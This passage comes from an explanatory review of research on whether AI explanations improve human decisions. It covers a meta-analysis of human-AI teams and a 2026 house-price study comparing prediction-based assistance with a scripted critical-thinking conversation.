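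In the version published in 2021, Alufaisan and colleagues compare their result with five earlier studies. The two that found explanations helped more than the prediction alone used hotel reviews and photographs of food. The three that found no benefit, or some harm, used tables about defendants and loans, apartments, and incomes. Those studies also differed in other ways, such as whether people chose between two answers or gave a number. Alufaisan and colleagues used tables, had people choose between two answers, and still found no benefit. This makes it a little more likely that predictions from tables are harder to explain usefully, perhaps because people can check a highlighted word or ingredient at a glance but can't check whether a rule about prior offences is sound.

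### Averages over many experiments

Guo, Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. According to Guo, Ustun and Hullman, about half of the studies in the meta-analysis included explanations, which did not significantly improve people's decisions.

Benefits and harms can cancel out in such an average. Persuasive explanations should help when the model is much better than the person and hurt when it is worse, and the meta-analysis covers many tasks. Studies with explanations may also differ from studies without them in their tasks, models or participants. Experiments that randomly assign people to see the output with or without an explanation avoid this problem, but most are too small to detect an improvement of two or three points.

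### House prices and critical thinking

In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) tested an alternative to explaining the model. They had 402 people judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for less than $100,000, between $100,000 and $200,000, or more than $200,000. Participants saw eight features of each house and named the ones that supported their answer. They judged five houses alone, then ten with help, then five more alone, except for a comparison group of 104 people who never had help.

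One group of 97 received the usual assistance: the model's prediction, its confidence and LIME importance scores. Another 97 saw evidence for and against each price range without a prediction. The remaining 104 had a scripted conversation about their own reasoning. For example, if someone based a high price on living area and overall condition, the system might ask how their confidence would change if they also considered the number of bedrooms. It then told them how that feature changed the model's confidence in their answer and how often similar houses in the data had sold in that range. It never revealed the model's prediction.

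People who received the usual assistance, which combined the prediction, the confidence score and the importance scores, were significantly more accurate than people with no help. No group saw the prediction alone, so the importance scores may have contributed a great deal to the improvement or nothing.

The conversation did not significantly change accuracy compared with any other group. People matched the model's wrong predictions less often than with the usual assistance (54 per cent, down from 67), but they also departed from its correct predictions more often (28 per cent, up from 20). The second change matters more because the model was right on eight of the ten houses. It lowered the average number of correct answers per person by about 0.6, while the first could have raised it by at most about 0.25.

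Tian and colleagues describe the lower rate of matching wrong predictions as a reduction in over-reliance. But people in the conversation group never saw those predictions, so they could match them only by reaching the same answer themselves or being led to it by the system's questions. Hiding the prediction might have lowered the rate just as much without any conversation. Testing this would require the same rate for people who had no help, but the researchers compared it only among the three groups with assistance.

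The reduction appeared only among people who said they were at least somewhat familiar with the property market. This fits the argument that people need some knowledge of the task to benefit from information about a model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence than a planned test would be, because the researchers divided participants in five different ways.

Participants also rated the conversation as more mentally demanding than the usual assistance, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer said they would have preferred a direct recommendation. None of the three kinds of help significantly affected how much people improved at judging houses by themselves.
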